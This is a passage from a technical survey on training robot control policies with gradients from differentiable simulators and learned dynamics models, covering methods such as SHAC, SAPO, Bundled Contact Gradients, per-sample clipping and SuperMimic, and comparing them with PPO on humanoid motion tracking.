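Cutting the window when contact becomes too stiff doesn't work well with many robots in parallel, because they touch the ground at different times. When Georgiev and colleagues cut each robot's window separately in SHAC, performance did not improve, probably because the gradients came from windows of different lengths. The full AHAC algorithm therefore uses one window length for all robots. It treats the limit on contact stiffness as a constraint, penalises violations at each step in the window, and uses these penalties to adjust the shared length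 during training.

AHAC outperformed SHAC on Ant. Using a fixed window of 29 steps, the length AHAC eventually converged to, gave part of the gain, and adapting the length during training gave more. AHAC also uses two critics, which made results more consistent between runs.

When all windows share one length, many still contain stiff contacts, so the full algorithm tunes the window length more than it avoids contact. Aditya and colleagues also object that if windows end at contacts, the gradient no longer directly measures how an action changes the motion after the impact. A jumping robot, for example, would have to learn from the critic how its take-off affects what happens after landing.

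### Leaving the policy's reactions out of the gradient

One term in each step's Jacobian, (∂g/∂a)(∂π/∂s), arises because the policy reacts to changes in the state. This term can make the gradient explode even if the physics is stable. Treating the policy's input as a constant during the backward pass removes it. The policy still reacts to the state when it runs, and its weights still get a gradient through every action.

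In SHAC, this requires changing one line of code. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) tested it with SHAC's original settings and found that it performed comparably to the full gradient.

Schnell and Thuerey drop the same term over whole rollouts. The update is then no longer the gradient of any objective, and it can circle a solution instead of approaching it. They therefore also compute the ordinary gradient and leave a weight unchanged if the two would move it in opposite directions. This requires two backward passes but only one simulation. On their control tasks, the advantage over the ordinary gradient grew as the tasks became harder.

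The approach can make gradients explode on a robot that needs feedback to stay stable. In the earlier example of a system that amplifies deviations by 1.1 per step, only the policy's reaction kept the gradient from exploding. For an unstable robot such as a humanoid, it is therefore safer to use the approach only with short windows.

### SAPO: rewarding noise

SHAC can still settle on poor behaviour that small changes do not improve. Xing, Luk and Oh (2024), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Multiphysics Simulation*, add a bonus for random actions. Their method, soft analytic policy optimization (SAPO), replaces each reward r in SHAC's objective with

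r + αE

where E is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, a measure of how spread out the actions are, and α sets the size of the bonus. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the entropy per motor is log σ + 1.42. The derivative of the bonus with respect to σ is α/σ, which becomes large as σ approaches zero. The bonus therefore keeps the policy from losing its randomness early in training. SAPO adjusts α automatically to keep the entropy near a target, and its critic counts future entropy as part of the return.

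Xing and colleagues suggest that the added noise smooths the objective, but their experiments measured performance, not smoothness. SAPO outperformed SHAC on all six of their tasks, which included soft materials as well as rigid robots. On Ant, it scored 4,536 against SHAC's 3,621. Its largest relative gain was on a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation, but SAPO only learned to catch the cube and keep it from falling.

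SAPO also makes other changes to SHAC, such as using two critics, letting the policy choose a different amount of noise in each state, and clipping the gradient's norm at 0.5 instead of 1. On a task in which a robot hand folds a piece of dough, SHAC scored 33, SHAC with these other changes scored 56, and the full method scored 90. The entropy bonus therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain. On separate rigid-body walking tasks, the other changes had little effect.

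### Softened contact

A simulator can also make contact itself smoother. The simulator that Xu and colleagues built for SHAC uses springs and dampers, but multiplies the damping by the penetration depth p. The contact force is

(k + cv)p

where v is the speed of penetration. The force is zero at first touch, so the damping doesn't switch on abruptly as it does in a simple spring model. Friction follows a ramp in sliding speed instead of flipping abruptly, so a foot that should stand still creeps. If friction rises by 1,000 newtons for each metre per second, a sideways force of 50 newtons makes the foot slide at 5 cm per second.

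Dojo softens contact by setting f · v to a small κ instead of zero. For a single contact, the error in the impulse is largest at the switch between touching and separating, where it equals √(κ/A). The impulse's derivative also changes fastest there, at a rate of 1/(4A√(Aκ)). With A = 1, lowering κ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the largest error from 0.1 to 0.01, but makes the derivative change ten times as fast at the switch.

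No fixed κ avoids this conflict, so Zhang and colleagues' adaptive barrier smoothing varies κ with the state of the contact. It softens the constraint where stiffness would make the variance explode, and is meant to keep the physics accurate elsewhere. Their analysis gives upper bounds on the variance and the bias.

Aditya and colleagues measured the harm from making contact too soft. They trained policies for a simulated G1 at three levels of contact stiffness κ (higher κ means stiffer contact in their model), then tested them in MuJoCo, which uses a different contact model. They did five test runs for each of four motions.

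| Stiffness κ | Falls in 20 runs | Extra foot penetration during training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

The last column shows how much deeper the feet sank into the ground in the training simulator than in MuJoCo. The policies had evidently come to depend on soft ground. Humanoid training therefore needs stiff contact, and the gradients need to be stabilised in some other way.

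### Bundled Contact Gradients

Bundled Contact Gradients (BCG), which Aditya and colleagues introduced in September 2026, keeps contact stiff and averages over several slightly different versions of each hard impact. They combine it with SHAC, using 32-step windows. In each control step, the simulator does the following:

1. It checks whether any contact force exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight. If none does, it simulates an ordinary step.
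2. If one does, it makes ten copies of the robot and shifts the position and velocity of the foot in contact randomly in each. The standard deviations are 1 cm and 2 cm per second. It converts these shifts into changes of the leg's joint angles and velocities.
3. It simulates all copies in parallel with the same action and stiff contact.
4. It averages the positions and velocities of the copies. The policy chooses its next action from this average state, which also determines the reward.
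5. It simulates the copies for a second control step with the new action, averages them again, and continues the rollout with one robot in the average state.

The backward pass treats the random shifts as constants and averages the gradients of the ten copies, so an extreme derivative in one copy contributes only a tenth of its value. Averaging derivatives can't recover the effect of a jump, so BCG needs contact that is stiff but still continuous.

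Averaging the copies in BCG smooths the simulated motion slightly, although Aditya and colleagues describe BCG as a way to stabilise gradients without softening the motion. Their description is true of each copy on its own. But if the foot slips in five copies and grips in the other five, for example, the rollout continues from a state halfway between the two, which no physical robot would have reached. This error is probably small because the program averages only at hard impacts and for only two control steps.

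In their experiments, BCG reduced the variance of the policy gradient on a jumping motion. It also reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth as many samples, while SHAC without BCG stalled at a low reward. After training, Aditya and colleagues moved the policies to MuJoCo and measured the average position error of the robot's body parts over five runs:

| Motion | SHAC with BCG | PPO |
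|---|---|---|
| Run | 34.1 ± 0.4 cm | 42.8 ± 0.7 cm |
| Jump | 18.6 ± 0.4 cm | 18.0 ± 0.2 cm |
| Fight | 13.5 ± 0.3 cm | 34.3 ± 1.4 cm |
| Dance | 18.5 ± 0.8 cm | 19.0 ± 0.1 cm |

BCG was clearly more accurate than PPO on running and fighting. The difference on dancing was within the variation between runs. PPO had a slightly smaller average error on jumping, but its character kept both feet on the ground, so average error is a poor measure of success on that motion.

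The BCG policies then ran on a physical G1 without further training, and the robot carried out the motions, each lasting only 15 seconds. Aditya and colleagues support this with videos but report neither tracking errors nor a success rate. They warn that tasks with constant hard contact could make BCG require more computation than PPO, and that users have to tune the size of the random shifts and the number of copies.

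### Clipping each sample

SHAC clips the gradient of the whole batch, scaling it down if its norm exceeds 1. When one sample's gradient is a billion times larger than the rest, as in Lu and Chen's humanoid experiments, clipping limits the size of the update, but its direction still comes almost entirely from the extreme sample.

Larger batches contain more such events. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 samples per update, and Lu and Chen's SHAC runs used 131,072, which is 64 times as many. If the events occur independently, the larger batch contains 64 times as many of them on average.

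Lu and Chen therefore clip each sample separately, to three times the median norm of the batch:

gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, 3m/‖gᵢ‖)

where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to one robot's action at one time step, and m is the median of these norms. For example, if five gradients have norms of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 10⁹, the median is 1, so the extreme gradient shrinks to 3 and the others don't change. The median makes a good reference because a few extreme samples hardly affect it, and because it follows the normal size of the gradients as training progresses.

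The program clips gradients at every step of the backward pass, before they flow into the policy network and on to earlier states, but it doesn't clip those that pass directly from one physical state to the previous one. In the final version of the method, clipping only the finished action gradients worked about as well, with average scores of 0.930 and 0.932, so the simpler approach may be enough.

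The rule shortens 9 to 21% of the gradients in each update. Most of these are only moderately large, but in one run that Lu and Chen monitored, the largest gradient was typically 10,000 to 100,000 times the median throughout training.

### The bias from clipping

Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient, even though it preserves the direction of each sample's gradient. Suppose 90% of samples have a gradient of +1 and 10% have a gradient of −20, so the average is −1.1. The median size is 1, so clipping at three times the median shortens −20 to −3, and the average becomes +0.6. The policy then moves in the wrong direction, and using more samples doesn't correct the error.

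The rule does even worse on the steep ramp discussed earlier. The median there is zero, so the rule removes the rare samples that contain the entire signal. A task in which success depends on one rare contact could have the same problem, but motion tracking is less at risk because it gives a reward at every step.

Using per-sample clipping matters much more than the exact threshold. After 1.5 hours, runs that clipped at 1, 3, 10 and 30 times the median scored 0.853, 0.869, 0.849 and 0.849, while all three runs without per-sample clipping diverged. These runs used residual actions, where the policy outputs a correction to the reference pose. When the policy had to output the whole pose, one of three runs without clipping diverged, and the other two averaged 0.570, compared with 0.862 with clipping.

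### Regression onto improved actions

*PODS* (policy optimization via differentiable simulation; Mora, Peychev and colleagues, 2021) uses the simulator's derivatives to improve the actions in a rollout, then trains the policy to imitate the improved actions. The gradient for the actions doesn't have to pass through the policy network, which helps keep it from exploding.

Mora and colleagues report that PODS achieves better final performance than other reinforcement learning methods on tasks that require a robot to handle a payload precisely. But when Xu and colleagues tested a version of PODS on swinging up a pole, it quickly got stuck in a poor solution. They attributed this to a lack of exploration, since PODS searches for the best step along the gradient and tries little else.

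Lu and Chen combine the idea with SHAC's windows and critic. For each action aₜ with clipped gradient gₜ, they set a target

yₜ = aₜ + δ · gₜ / RMS(g)

where RMS(g) is the root mean square of all gradient components in the batch. With δ = 0.03, the targets differ from the original actions by 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees, in root mean square. The policy then takes eight regression steps towards the targets. This makes better use of each simulation than a single gradient step, and the policy has no reason to move further once it has reached the targets.

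Clipping is essential here because RMS(g) depends strongly on extreme values. After clipping, no gradient norm exceeds 3m, and at least half of them are m or more. For a robot with 29 motors, RMS(g) is then at least m/√58. The root-mean-square change across one sample's joints is therefore at most

δ · (3m/√29) / (m/√58) = 3√2 · δ ≈ 0.13 radians

or about 7 degrees. Without clipping, one huge gradient in a batch of 262,144 samples would move its own target by about 15 radians, more than two full turns, while the other targets would barely move. In the final version of the method, every run without per-sample clipping collapsed within about 100 updates.

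Lu and Chen also changed other parts of earlier versions of the method one at a time, with three runs per setting, and compared scores after about 1.6 hours. The baseline scored 0.862 when the policy output whole poses and 0.871 when it output corrections.

| Change | Effect with whole poses | Effect with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No per-sample clipping | −0.292; one run diverged | All three runs diverged |
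| One gradient step instead of regression | −0.053 | −0.041 |
| 32-step windows instead of 64 | −0.040 | −0.040; an additional run collapsed |
| Windows continue from the last state instead of starting from stored states | +0.018 | +0.020 |

Training fails without per-sample clipping, while regression and longer windows improve results moderately. The last row supports SHAC's simpler approach of continuing each rollout where the previous window ended. All these results come from one robot and one kind of task. No experiment has compared per-sample clipping with BCG in the same simulator, although the two methods could be combined.

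### Choosing a remedy

Together, the plots of gradient size described earlier, the critic's predictions and a test in a second simulator usually narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The largest gradient is thousands of times the median or more, but the median is stable | Rare events, such as near-contact between the feet | Clip each sample to about three times the batch median |
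| The median grows steadily with the number of steps | The motion or the policy's reactions are unstable | Shorten the window; if the physics itself is stable, leave the policy's reactions out of the gradient |
| The critic's predictions run away and the return collapses | The window is too short | Lengthen the window; use two critics |
| Gradients disagree mainly at hard impacts | Stiff contact | Use BCG or adaptive smoothing |
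| The policy works in training but falls in a simulator with stiffer contact | The training contact is too soft | Increase the stiffness and stabilise the gradients with BCG |
| The robot settles on a poor behaviour, such as standing still | The policy is stuck or ignores later rewards | Check the critic; add an entropy bonus |
| Training is stable but each update is expensive | The program uses each simulation for only one step | Use several regression steps towards improved actions |
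| Most gradients are zero, or clipping reverses the average | Rare samples contain the signal | Avoid clipping; use sampled gradients or a test such as DDCG |

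## Differentiating through a learned model of the dynamics

All the remedies so far need a simulator that provides derivatives, and most simulators don't. An alternative is to train a neural network to imitate the simulator and then backpropagate through the network. This works with any simulator, and the derivatives of a smooth network can't become infinite. But these surrogate gradients are derivatives of the network rather than of the system in which the policy will run, so an inaccurate network can push the policy in the wrong direction.

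### The procedure

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program runs the current policy in the simulator, usually with added noise, and stores every state s, action a and next state s′.
2. It fits a network f̂ that predicts the next state, by minimising the average of ‖f̂(s, a) − s′‖².
3. It freezes the network's weights, starts from a stored state and lets the policy act inside the network for h steps, with ŝₜ₊₁ = f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ).
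4. It adds up the predicted rewards, adds a critic's estimate of the rewards after step h, and backpropagates through all h predictions to get the gradient for the policy's weights.
5. It updates the policy and returns to step 1, because the new policy will visit states that the network hasn't seen.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in SHAC, except that f̂ replaces the simulator. Data from earlier policies remain useful because the dynamics don't depend on which policy chose an action.

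### PILCO, stochastic value gradients, MAAC and Dreamer

PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, whose predictions come with error bars that widen away from the data. It passes a normal distribution of states through this model and differentiates the expected cost. Training therefore accounts for the model's uncertainty, and PILCO can learn from very little data. However, it needs a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

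Heess, Wayne and colleagues introduced stochastic value gradients in 2015. They used neural networks and, in the main version, took the states from recorded trajectories instead of predicted ones. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), the program treats the model's prediction error as noise and holds it fixed. For example, if the model predicts a position of 1.00 metres but the robot was actually at 1.03, the noise is 0.03 metres. With this noise added, the model reproduces the recorded trajectory exactly, so only its derivatives affect the result.

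In *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (MAAC, 2020), Clavera, Fu and Abbeel returned to predicted states but kept the rollouts short and used a Q-function to estimate the remaining return. They measured the gradient error on a simple linear system where they could calculate the correct gradient. As the rollouts became longer, the error first fell, because discounting reduced the influence of the Q-function's errors, and then rose, because the model's errors were magnified over more steps. *Imagined Value Gradients* (2019) warns that gradient-based training readily exploits a model's errors, and it averages the gradients for every rollout length from 1 to N. With N = 5, the first predicted state contributes to all five gradients but the last to only one.

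Dreamer (Hafner and colleagues, 2020) made the approach work with camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how these numbers change. The policy learns entirely from rollouts in this latent space. Deng describes a later version, DreamerV3, as backpropagating through its model, but *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2024) says it trains its policy with sampled gradients.

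A learned model's derivatives can also improve individual actions while the robot is running. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five short action sequences from a policy, improves each with one gradient step, and executes the first action of the best sequence. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling-based planner it replaces. Earlier gradient-based planners mostly did worse than sampling, but Dream-MPC did better than sampling overall on 24 tasks.

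### SuperMimic

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train one policy for the G1 humanoid on up to 264 hours of human motion. A single dynamics model works for all the motions because the robot is always the same. The model's prediction error over eight steps stayed between 0.007 and 0.011 on a normalised scale as the data increased from 1 hour to 264.

The simulator, MuJoCo Warp, only provides training data. SuperMimic fits the model to stretches of eight steps, or 0.16 seconds. The model starts from a recorded state and receives the recorded actions, but predicts each later state from its own previous predictions. It therefore learns to correct its own errors, and Liao and colleagues report that it remains stable in much longer rollouts. The model also receives the friction, the joint calibration errors and the position of the torso's centre of mass, which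 the simulator varies between episodes, so its predictions can be deterministic.

The policy then trains on imagined rollouts of 32 steps. A fall normally ends an episode abruptly, which would give no useful gradient. SuperMimic instead predicts the probability d of termination at each step and multiplies later rewards by 1 − d. If d is 0.1 for three consecutive steps, rewards after that count for 0.9³, or about 73%, of their full value.

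As with SHAC, the critic allows shorter rollouts. Training without a critic failed with 8 or 16 steps, but 16 steps with a critic did as well as 32 without one, and 32 steps with a critic reached the target score fastest. Increasing the rollouts from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled the training time and lowered the final score. When pushed while standing still, the robot trained with a critic settled within 2.4 seconds even if the push changed its velocity by 4 metres per second, while the robot trained without one kept stumbling after a push that changed its velocity by 0.5 metres per second.

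To test whether the derivatives themselves helped, Liao and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO inside the learned model. PPO needed about 64 times as many imagined steps as SuperMimic to reach PPO's best score, so the speed of the learned model can't explain the whole gain. The final policy ran on a physical G1, where it performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips.

### Why a network's gradient is bounded

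A neural network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function to each number. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If the activation function's slope never exceeds c in size, the chain rule limits the Jacobian of a network with n weight matrices to

L = cⁿ⁻¹ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

Lu and Chen point out that this limit holds in every state. A simulator has no such limit, as the near-contacts between the feet in NablaEngine showed.

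For SiLU, the activation function in SuperMimic, c is about 1.1. A network with four weight matrices of norm 1 therefore has L = 1.1³, or about 1.3. If each norm is 2, L is about 21.

The limit applies to one step, and a rollout multiplies the steps together. If the policy's steepness is at most P, each step, including the policy's reaction, can amplify a change in the state by up to L√(1 + P²), and h steps by up to that factor to the power h. For example, take

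s′ = (s + a)/√2 and a = s

Here L and P are both 1, but the state grows by a factor of √2 per step, or 65,536 over 32 steps.

With L = 21, the limit over 32 steps is above 10⁴² even without the policy's reactions, so gradients can still explode through a learned model although its derivatives are finite. Real networks usually stay far below the limit. In a reproduction of SuperMimic that Lu and Chen examined, the largest gradients over 32 steps were at most about 1,350 times the median. NablaEngine's exact gradients had similar extremes in this test.

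### Variance, bias and spectral normalization

Zhang and colleagues derived bounds on the variance and bias of these gradients. Leaving discounting aside, their variance bound is proportional to

h⁴ · (LP)⁴ʰ / N

where N is the number of rollouts and values of L or P below 1 count as 1. Going from 3 to 15 steps multiplies h⁴ by 625. If L is 1.1 and P is 1, it also multiplies the second factor by 97.

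The bias bound has one term for errors in the model's derivatives and another for errors in the critic's derivatives. If the dynamics, the model and the policy all have a steepness of at most 1, the best rollout length is roughly proportional to

(1/(1 − γ)) · εᵥ/(εᵥ + εf)

where εᵥ is the error in the critic's derivatives and εf the error in the model's. Long rollouts are therefore best when the model is good and the critic is poor. For steeper dynamics, Zhang and colleagues recommend finding the length by trial and error.

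They also propose spectral normalization, which divides every weight matrix by its norm:

W ← W/‖W‖

The product of the norms is then 1. The norm of W is its largest singular value, which power iteration estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose. According to *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), a single iteration is accurate enough in practice. Normalising both the model and the policy removes the exponential factor from Zhang and colleagues' bound, although the example with √2 shows that some growth is still possible.

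Limiting the steepness also limits what the network can represent. A network with a steepness of at most 1 can't reproduce a system that multiplies its state s by 1.1 at each step, unless it predicts only the change in the state, 0.1s. Collisions are even harder to represent because a small change in position has a large effect.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that normalization helped. With 15-step rollouts on Hopper and 10-step rollouts on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the variance exploded and training failed unless they applied it. Using a simulator that provides derivatives, they also found that normalization increased the bias, but the policies still earned higher rewards. Training with analytic gradients through the simulator itself took 20 times as many steps to reach a comparable return on Hopper, and failed on another robot. Their paper defines that method as backpropagating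 over full rollouts without a critic, so the comparison doesn't show that smoothness alone made the difference.

### Accurate predictions with wrong derivatives

The fitting procedure rewards accurate predictions, but the policy gradient uses derivatives, and a model can have one without the other. Suppose the true dynamics are s′ = s + a and the program collects data with the policy a = −0.5s. Every recorded next state is then 0.5s. Several models fit these data perfectly:

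| Model | Prediction on the data | Derivative with respect to the action |
|---|---|---|
| s + a (true) | 0.5s | 1 |
| 0.5s | 0.5s | 0 |
| −a | 0.5s | −1 |

With the last model, training would move the actions in exactly the wrong direction. Adding noise w to the recorded actions reveals the error, because the true next state becomes 0.5s + w while the last model predicts 0.5s − w. SuperMimic adds this kind of noise during data collection, although Liao and colleagues consider it optional.

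*On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined the same problem in a small linear system where the true gradient is known. For some combinations of policy and model error, the model's gradient had the wrong sign. Correcting the model with data from the current policy made the gradient error much smaller.

A less accurate model can also have better derivatives. In the bouncing-ball example, the simulated final height as a function of the starting height q was a sawtooth whose teeth sloped the wrong way. The line 0.9 − q differs from the simulated heights by up to 10 cm but has the correct slope. A network that smooths out the teeth would learn something close to this line. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the model error in their theory as the difference between Jacobians, not between predicted states.

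### Simulating forwards, differentiating the model backwards

State errors accumulate during a rollout in a learned model. If each prediction adds an error of 1 mm and the system amplifies deviations by a factor of 1.1 per step, the predicted position is off by about 20 cm after 32 steps. The program then computes derivatives at states the robot would never have reached.

*First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2025) avoids this by separating the two passes. The simulator computes every next state in the forward pass, and the backward pass uses the learned model's Jacobians, evaluated at the simulator's states. The method uses the idea behind stochastic value gradients, but with short windows and a critic, as in SHAC. The critic also learns from the simulator's states instead of states predicted by the learned model.

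When Amigo and colleagues replaced the simulator's states with the model's predictions and changed nothing else, average final performance fell by almost half. The decoupled gradient was also closer in direction to the gradient from a differentiable simulator than the gradient computed from the model's predictions was, which supports their explanation. They then trained policies in a non-differentiable simulator and ran them on a physical Go2, a four-legged robot, which walked and also balanced on its front legs.

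Decoupling doesn't correct errors in the model's derivatives. If the true system amplifies changes by a factor of 1.10 per step and the model's derivative is 1.12, the gradient over 32 steps is 78% too large. It also needs a new simulation for every policy update. SuperMimic accepts some error in the states because its model runs more than ten times faster than the simulator.

### PWM and smoother objectives

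Georgiev and colleagues argue that a learned model can be better for training than the true dynamics because it is smoother. They tested this on a version of the ball-and-wall problem in which the ball sticks to the wall on contact. They fitted two small networks to the distance as a function of the angle, then ran gradient descent on the true function and on each network.

| Function | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best result |
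|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| Standard network (ReLU) | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| Smoother network (SimNorm) | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The least accurate function gave by far the best result. The standard network also smoothed the jump but had a local optimum where the search got stuck. These results all come from a single starting angle, so they show that smoothness can matter more than accuracy, but not how often it does.

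They also compared gradients on the double pendulum. Gradients from learned models had lower variance and a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. This ratio doesn't measure bias, so a model that always returned the same wrong gradient would have an infinite ratio.

On walking tasks, PWM reached higher rewards than SHAC, which used the simulator's own derivatives, but PWM didn't scale well to the largest task, a humanoid with 152 muscles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned model's smoothness, because the methods also differed in other ways. PWM started with a model pretrained on existing data and used three critics, while SHAC as published uses one. SHAC also lacked per-sample gradient clipping, so a few extreme gradients could have spoiled its updates.

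### Exact and surrogate gradients on the same trajectories

Lu and Chen's paired comparison, mentioned earlier as evidence that variance is the main obstacle on the G1, used a policy from their reproduction of SuperMimic. They ran the policy in NablaEngine and recorded every state and action. They then computed the gradient of the return with respect to each action twice, once with the simulator's Jacobians and once with the learned model's at the same states, keeping everything else identical. The table shows how closely the directions of the two gradients agreed at two stages of training.

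| Samples | Median cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 to 0.91 | about 25° |
| Smallest 10% of exact gradients | 0.96 to 0.98 | 11° to 16° |
| Largest 0.1% of exact gradients | 0.39 to 0.67 | 48° to 67° |

In the largest 0.1%, the model's gradient was typically only 35 to 43% as large as the exact gradient, and in some samples it pointed in the opposite direction.

This test used the simulator's states, so it left out the errors that accumulate in imagined rollouts. Lu and Chen ran a further test with InstantTrack, an improved open-source implementation of SuperMimic's method. Over whole windows starting from the same states, the learned model's gradient and the exact gradient had a median cosine of 0.76 to 0.88. They then changed the actions by a small amount along each clipped gradient and measured the actual improvement. After an hour of training, the learned model's gradient gave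 95 to 97% of the exact gradient's improvement, compared with 87 to 89% after 15 minutes.

These figures depend on a good model. With a weaker one, the median cosine was only 0.08 early in training and 0.40 to 0.47 later, and 13 to 30% of the gradients pointed in the opposite direction from the exact ones.

### Is the learned model smoother or only cheaper?

Researchers interpret the success of learned models in two ways. Georgiev and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a learned model's smoothness justifies its bias, because the true derivatives of contact are too erratic to follow and a network averages out the erratic parts. Lu and Chen argue that SuperMimic succeeded because it used derivatives at all, and that the learned model was only a faster way to get them. They estimate that one policy update with exact gradients from MuJoCo Warp's unofficial adjoint took 16 times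 as long as an update in SuperMimic.

Lu and Chen's experiments with the weaker model help separate the two explanations. Without per-sample clipping and regression onto improved actions, policies scored 0.80 with the model's gradients and 0.81 with exact ones. With both techniques, they scored 0.80 and 0.86 in two runs with the model's gradients, and 0.91 with exact ones. The exact gradients therefore contained more useful information, but they only helped once clipping limited the extreme samples. The same techniques didn't improve InstantTrack, whose gradients came from a better model.

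For motion tracking on the G1, the evidence favours Lu and Chen's explanation. Clipping removes the few harmful samples, whereas a learned model introduces some bias into every sample. But clipping can't restore information that the exact gradient lacks, such as the jump in distance when a ball clears a wall. A smooth model can turn that jump into a slope, so its bias is easier to justify in tasks where a single contact decides the outcome. None of these experiments has tested this advantage on a robot.

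## Deciding between analytic gradients and sampling

Derivatives from a simulator or a learned model are worth the extra work only if they train a better policy than sampling does, or train one faster. On humanoid motion tracking, they now do both by a wide margin. The evidence from other tasks is weaker, and sampling often does better when the reward is all or nothing.

### Comparisons from 2022 to mid-2026

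When Xu and colleagues introduced SHAC in 2022, they compared it with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored data. Neither uses the simulator's derivatives. On tasks that included some known to suit sampling, SHAC did better in both simulated steps and training time. On a humanoid with more than 150 muscles, it cut training time by a factor of over 17 compared with the best established method. A large gain is plausible there, because the variance of the sampled gradient grows with the number of motors or muscles. But the simulator used softened contact, so we can't infer from this result how SHAC would compare when contact is stiff.

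*Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* tested policies whose only input is camera images. Its method, D.Va, backpropagates through the physics but not through the rendering. It trained a humanoid to run in four hours on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4080, and reached about four times the return of competing methods. The paper tested four tasks, with five random seeds for each.

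D.Va needed about as many simulated steps as DrQ-v2, CURL and DreamerV3 but much less time, because those methods reuse old data for many network updates and spend almost none of their time on simulation. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, since over 500 experiments went into tuning the competitors and none into tuning D.Va. However, the comparison did not include PPO, which also discards its data after a few updates and so might have closed part of the gap. D.Va's critic also had access to the robot's exact state during training, while DrQ-v2 and CURL learned from images alone.

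In June 2026, Deng compared analytic gradients with PPO on four simple tasks with smooth rewards and no contact forces. The table shows how many times more steps PPO needed than analytic gradients to reach a target return.

| Task | Simulated steps | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Move a point to a target | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Steer a point around obstacles | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Move a T-shaped block into position | 1.07 | 3.9 |
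| Reach with a seven-joint arm | at least 4.3 | at least 15.9 |

The figures for the arm are minimums because PPO apparently never reached the target return. The obstacle figures are unreliable because both methods finished below the target on average. Counting gradient steps also favours the analytic method, because PPO is designed to take many steps on each batch, each needing little computation. Deng ran only four simulations in parallel, whereas PPO for robots often uses thousands. Deng also didn't compare training times.

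### Forty motion clips on a humanoid

Lu and Chen published the most detailed comparison in October 2026. They trained one policy for the simulated G1 humanoid to imitate all 40 clips of LAFAN1, a dataset with 2.45 hours of human motion. Their method, VMimic, combines per-sample clipping, regression onto improved actions and 64-step windows. They trained in NablaEngine and scored the results in MuJoCo Warp. A perfect score is 1, and a policy that falls scores nothing for the rest of the clip. Times are for one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card.

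| Method | Runs | Time to reach 0.721 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMimic | 5 | 1.5 minutes | 0.929 at its plateau, first reached after 78 minutes |
| PPO | 1 | 298 minutes | 0.721 on average over the last half-hour of a 6-hour run |
| PPO, longer training | 3 | 266 minutes | 0.782 after about 14 to 17 hours |
| PPO, larger network | 1 | Not within 6 hours | 0.662 after 6 hours |
| SHAC, published version | 3 | Never | 0.384 when exploding gradients halted it, within 4 minutes |
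| SHAC, gradient limit relaxed | 3 | Within 30 minutes | 0.820 after 3 hours |

The longer PPO runs used slower graphics cards, and Lu and Chen converted the run times by counting updates. These runs were still improving slowly at the end, so 0.782 isn't PPO's limit. After six hours, the policy from the single PPO run fell in 8 of the 40 clips, while the final VMimic policies didn't fall in any.

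When Lu and Chen let SHAC, a 2022 method, continue past its gradient limit, it took half an hour to reach a score that took PPO more than four hours. VMimic's refinements therefore account for only part of its advantage over PPO.

### Testing the comparison with PPO

Lu and Chen didn't tune PPO for this task. They took its settings from BeyondMimic, a humanoid tracking system that trains a separate policy for each motion, and used them to train one policy for all 40 motions. VMimic, by contrast, went through several versions and many experiments. Better tuning would probably help PPO, but it would have to reach 0.721 roughly 200 times faster to match VMimic.

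PPO did no better with a larger network and a different way of choosing starting states. In SuperMimic's separate experiments, PPO scored 0.72 after 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs. VMimic outputs corrections to the reference pose, but this explains little of its lead over PPO, since an earlier version that output whole poses scored 0.850 after one hour, compared with PPO's 0.544.

Both methods ran faster on the specialised engine, NablaEngine, than on MuJoCo Warp, a general engine that can also simulate other robots. A PPO update took 0.123 seconds on NablaEngine and 0.355 seconds on MuJoCo Warp. An update of the whole-pose version of VMimic took 0.37 seconds on NablaEngine and 1.63 seconds on MuJoCo Warp with its unofficial adjoint. This version still scored 0.743 after an hour on MuJoCo Warp, where PPO would need about 14 hours to reach 0.721 if each update helped as much as on NablaEngine.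 The advantage on a general engine is therefore at least 14-fold rather than 200-fold, and part of this reduction comes from using an older version of VMimic.

These training times exclude the time spent writing the backward pass. NablaEngine's backward pass covers only the G1, so another robot would need its own. If writing one took 400 hours and saved five hours per training run, it would take 80 runs to recover the time. Anyone training the G1 can skip this work because NablaEngine is open source.

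A learned model avoids most of this work. InstantTrack, which gets its derivatives from a neural network, also passed 0.721 in 1.5 minutes, although it levelled off at 0.890. A team whose simulator has no derivatives can therefore still get much of the speed-up on motion tracking. Lu and Chen tested only tracking, so it is unclear whether any of these gains carry over to other humanoid tasks.

### When fewer samples save time

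Training time is the number of simulated steps multiplied by the time per step, including the network updates. Analytic gradients are therefore faster only if

(steps with PPO) / (steps with analytic gradients) > (time per analytic step) / (time per PPO step)

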